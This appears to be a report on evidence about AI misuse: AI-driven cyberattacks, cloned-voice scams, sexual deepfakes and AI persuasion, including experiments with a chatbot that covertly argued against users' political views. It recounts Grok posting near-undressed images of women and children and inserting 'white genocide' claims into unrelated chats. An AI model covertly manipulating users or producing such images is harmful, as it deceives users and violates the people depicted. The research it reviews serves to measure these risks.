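### The race to patch

The transition period that the experts had warned about seems to have begun. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the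 use of such flaws. Horne expected attacks to increase because AI could find old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, together with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The marginal risk is hard to judge because we can't tell from the figures how many of these attacks people would have carried out by hand anyway. But AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which is especially bad for organisations that neglect basic security.

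David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. One reason is that an attacker loses little if its AI agent crashes a server, but a hospital cannot let a defensive agent take that risk with patient records. This is close to the first of the experts' conditions, but AI can already find flaws and write repairs, and the bottleneck is trusting it to change systems that people rely on. The evidence up to December 2026 supports Chismon's view for organisations that patch slowly. It is weaker for large software companies, which can use AI to fix their products before attackers see the flaws.

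Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. The agency addressed the warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to every organisation, including those that might think themselves too small or obscure to attract a skilled hacker. The fastest run cost only about $50, so being obscure offers less protection than it did.

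### Limits on access and training

Companies can try to give defenders better AI than attackers by controlling who uses their most capable models. This helps a small clinic with no security staff less, because the clinic will benefit only if its software suppliers use such models and it installs their patches promptly. The approach also depends on competitors' models being weaker or similarly restricted.

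Such controls cannot work for open-weight models, which the attackers in the NCSC's November account were already using. A developer could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data, but much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which the developer can't remove without making the model worse at other tasks. Defenders need those skills too, and the experts had already pointed out in January 2025 that a measure that makes AI less useful for attack can easily make it less useful for finding and repairing flaws.

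## Fake content: scams, intimate imagery and the manipulation of opinion

Fake content can harm the people it imitates or deceives, and it can also be used to sway public opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* treated these as separate risks, with harm to individuals already established and the effect on public opinion unclear.

Much of the difference is due to scale, since a scammer only has to fool one person once, while a propagandist has to reach many people and change enough of their minds to matter.

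### Cloned voices and extortion

*How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes criminals' early use of voice cloning. One employee sent 220,000 euros to a foreign bank account because he thought his boss had authorised it. Two elderly parents paid 21,000 Canadian dollars because they believed their son urgently needed it for legal fees. Another couple received a $1 million ransom demand for their 15-year-old daughter, who turned out to be safe. Some of the tools needed only a minute of recorded speech to clone a voice.

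Kapoor and Narayanan doubt many claims about malicious AI, but they accepted that cloning a voice in real time was a new ability, unlike faking a photograph, which a skilled person could already do with ordinary software. Clare and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

A criminal can extort someone by making a fake compromising image of them and threatening to release it unless they pay or send real intimate pictures. The victim knows the image is fake, but the threat works because other people may not. Some athletes have also lost business deals over fabricated pictures of them taking drugs.

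Nobody knows how much money criminals take through scams that use AI-generated content. Companies and individuals are often too embarrassed to report their losses. Victims of phone scams may also never learn whether the voice was cloned, so even a complete count of fraud would not show how much was due to AI. The OECD's database of AI incidents shows a steep rise since 2021 in cases involving generated content, but it includes only reported cases, so greater public attention may explain some of the rise.

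### Intimate images and what the figures count

The best-known figure on deepfakes comes from a 2019 count by the company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. On the five most popular websites for pornographic deepfakes, all the content targeted women. The 96% is a share of videos and does not measure how many people they harmed. For example, if 96 pornographic deepfakes grew tenfold and 4 others grew a hundredfold, the pornographic share would fall to 71% (960 out of 1,360), even though there would be ten times as many pornographic videos. The count also predates today's image and video generators, yet the 2026 report still quotes it in the present tense.

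Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found in 2024 that 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months. Among children aged 8 to 15, the figure was 50%. These figures cover only deepfakes that people noticed, and they don't measure harm. Exposure could rise while serious harm fell, or the reverse, because a joke video of a politician might reach millions of people and hurt nobody, while a fake nude shared among thirty classmates can be devastating.

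A survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries comes closer to measuring how common this harm is. Clare and colleagues report that 2.2% of respondents said someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. The true share may be higher, because people do not always find out that such images exist.

The evidence on children consists mostly of individual cases. Pupils have used "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, against classmates, mostly girls. In 2023 researchers found hundreds of child sexual abuse images in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. Among UK adults who told Ofcom they had recently seen sexual deepfakes, 17% thought some showed minors. Nobody has established how common such material is in schools.

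Victims have good reasons not to report an image, since reporting it means showing it to more people and may provoke whoever made it. The experts also described a "silencing effect", in which people avoid politics or journalism for fear of becoming a target. The evidence was largely anecdotal, and the effect would be hard to measure because it consists of things people decided not to do.

### Labels, watermarks and laws

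Labels and watermarks are meant to help people recognise fakes. In one experiment, participants watched AI-generated videos of a public figure alongside real ones. Warning labels raised the detection rate from 10.7% to 21.6%, but most people still missed the fakes.

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can identify the output. Skilled users can remove it, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch it off. Software that looks for other traces of AI is also less reliable outside the laboratory. Clare and colleagues cite a study in which detection tools performed about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on standard test sets.

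Better detection would help a bank check a caller's voice, but it would do much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who can be humiliated even if viewers know the image is fake. The experts noted that viewers often keep their first emotional response after learning the truth. Child sexual abuse material is also harmful however it is made.

Stopping the images from being made or shared is more useful. Developers can filter sexual content out of a model's training data, which Clare and colleagues describe as an emerging and effective way to make intimate fakes harder to produce. Platforms can remove images, and a service called Stop NCII coordinates removal across several platforms.

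In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

A scandal at the start of 2026 showed the limits of removing images after they are posted. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear almost undressed. Grok posted the results in public. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, British and European regulators opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. Because one company supplied both the image generator and the audience, an image could spread widely before its victim knew it existed. A 48-hour removal deadline helps after the victim finds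 the image, but only safeguards on the generator can prevent the earlier spread.

### From intention to effect

A campaign to manipulate public opinion has to produce content, distribute it and persuade people to believe it, and those beliefs then have to affect society. The International AI Safety Report found strong evidence that AI helps produce the content, but progressively less evidence that it helps with each later stage. The report attributed the weaker evidence to gaps in research and cautioned that it does not prove such campaigns fail.

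AI makes content cheap to produce, and readers often cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing. The report also cites a trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which people were as likely to agree with an AI opponent in a debate as with a human one. The AI was more persuasive when it had the kind of personal information people put on social media. In later research, some studies found that personalisation increased persuasion by about three percentage points, while others found little or no effect.

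In another experiment, participants rated AI-generated fake news as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people, but were willing to share both at a similar rate, about 12%. The experts concluded that fabricated stories can easily go viral whoever writes them. That goes further than the result, which shows that AI stories are at no great disadvantage once somebody has seen them, because most stories of either kind never find an audience.

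The evidence was weakest on effects. Of the 99 studies of fake news in one review, only eight had tried to measure its direct impact. Those eight generally found that a small number of people consumed most of the fake news, which casts doubt on the idea that it swings elections.

### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Cheap content might change little, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, because getting a story into people's feeds costs far more than writing it, and AI reduces only the cost of writing. If distribution was already the bottleneck, cheaper or even better content should not make campaigns much more successful.

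Their main example is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly unsettled the stock market in 2023. The AI-generated image had visible errors, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The fake picture spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark that made it look like a news organisation, and because several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it.

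One reply is that persuasive content can spread even if its maker has no audience, because social media algorithms promote whatever holds people's attention. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the same essay that synthetic entertainment videos have had tens of millions of views on platforms where it matters little who made them. Another reply is that the problem has changed since 2023, because hundreds of millions of people now talk to a chatbot every week. A chatbot company that wanted to influence its users would already have an audience.

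Early monitoring supported Kapoor and Narayanan's view. By February 2026, AI companies investigating influence operations on their services had found little evidence that the content was widely shared, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. But neither finding covers private conversations with chatbots. Two experiments later in 2026 provided much better evidence about those.

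### One long conversation and eight weeks of hints

AI is now better than expert humans at persuading people in writing. In experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

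The AI's advantage came from volume, as it averaged 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and participants were bad at noticing false ones.

AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

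When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to take part in a study and sit through the conversation, whereas a campaign would first have to find willing listeners. Political scientists therefore distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two later survey experiments with 19,145 participants, which also measured acceptance rather than reception, and found that leading models were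 more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The most direct test of both steps is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

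The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may have had no effect on this measure. But a more sensitive scale of three questions showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot was less persuasive partly because it rarely raised basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often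 as others but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, when it was strongest. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert method's effect was larger, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

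Kapoor and Narayanan were right that producing persuasive material is not enough, but distribution, in their sense, is not the only other obstacle. The covert chatbot had access to its users for eight weeks but lacked their sustained attention to the subject, which AI does not make easier to get.

The experiment does not rule out a stronger covert campaign. The chatbot had cautious instructions, and a company could also train a model to be persuasive. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid people to use the chatbot often, so opinions in a major election should be harder to change.

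### Small effects on many people

The average effect on the electorate is the share of voters reached multiplied by the average change among them. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to have an open conversation with an AI model, and that each conversation has the effect found in the experiment:

0.02 × 21 = 0.42 percentage points.

Now suppose that half of all voters use a chatbot that covertly argues for the same policy:

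0.5 × 1 = 0.5 percentage points.

The weaker method has a slightly larger total effect because it reaches 25 times as many people. Either result could decide a very close vote, but both are uncertain. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, 21 points would fall to about 3 within ten months, and the average change would be only 0.06 points. For the covert method, the average change could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.85 points. Participants in the experiment were also given arguments against their existing views, while a real campaign would waste some of its effort on people who already agreed.

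Only a company that runs a very popular chatbot could try the covert method on half the electorate, and it would risk discovery. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people quickly noticed. The chatbot in the experiment was far subtler, but its users still rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also check for changes in a chatbot's answers by repeatedly asking it the same questions.

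Labels probably do little to protect people against open persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. The participants may have been judging reasonably, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

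### How companies rank the risk

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious dangers. OpenAI tracked it alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy in the first version of its safety framework. When OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion, its recent models had already reached the company's "medium" level for that risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

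The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It does not track persuasion or include it in the five further categories that OpenAI chose to research. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A slow change in public opinion could hardly meet that standard, however much it damaged a democracy.

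OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that covering persuasion had been one of the best things about the original framework and that other companies' frameworks did not cover it.

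One of those companies, Google DeepMind (2025), added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. OpenAI still covers the subject in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control.

Whichever document covers the risk, a test of how persuasive a model is in one conversation measures only part of it. Velez and colleagues recommend also measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. Chatbot companies are in the best position to do this because they hold the records of their users' conversations.
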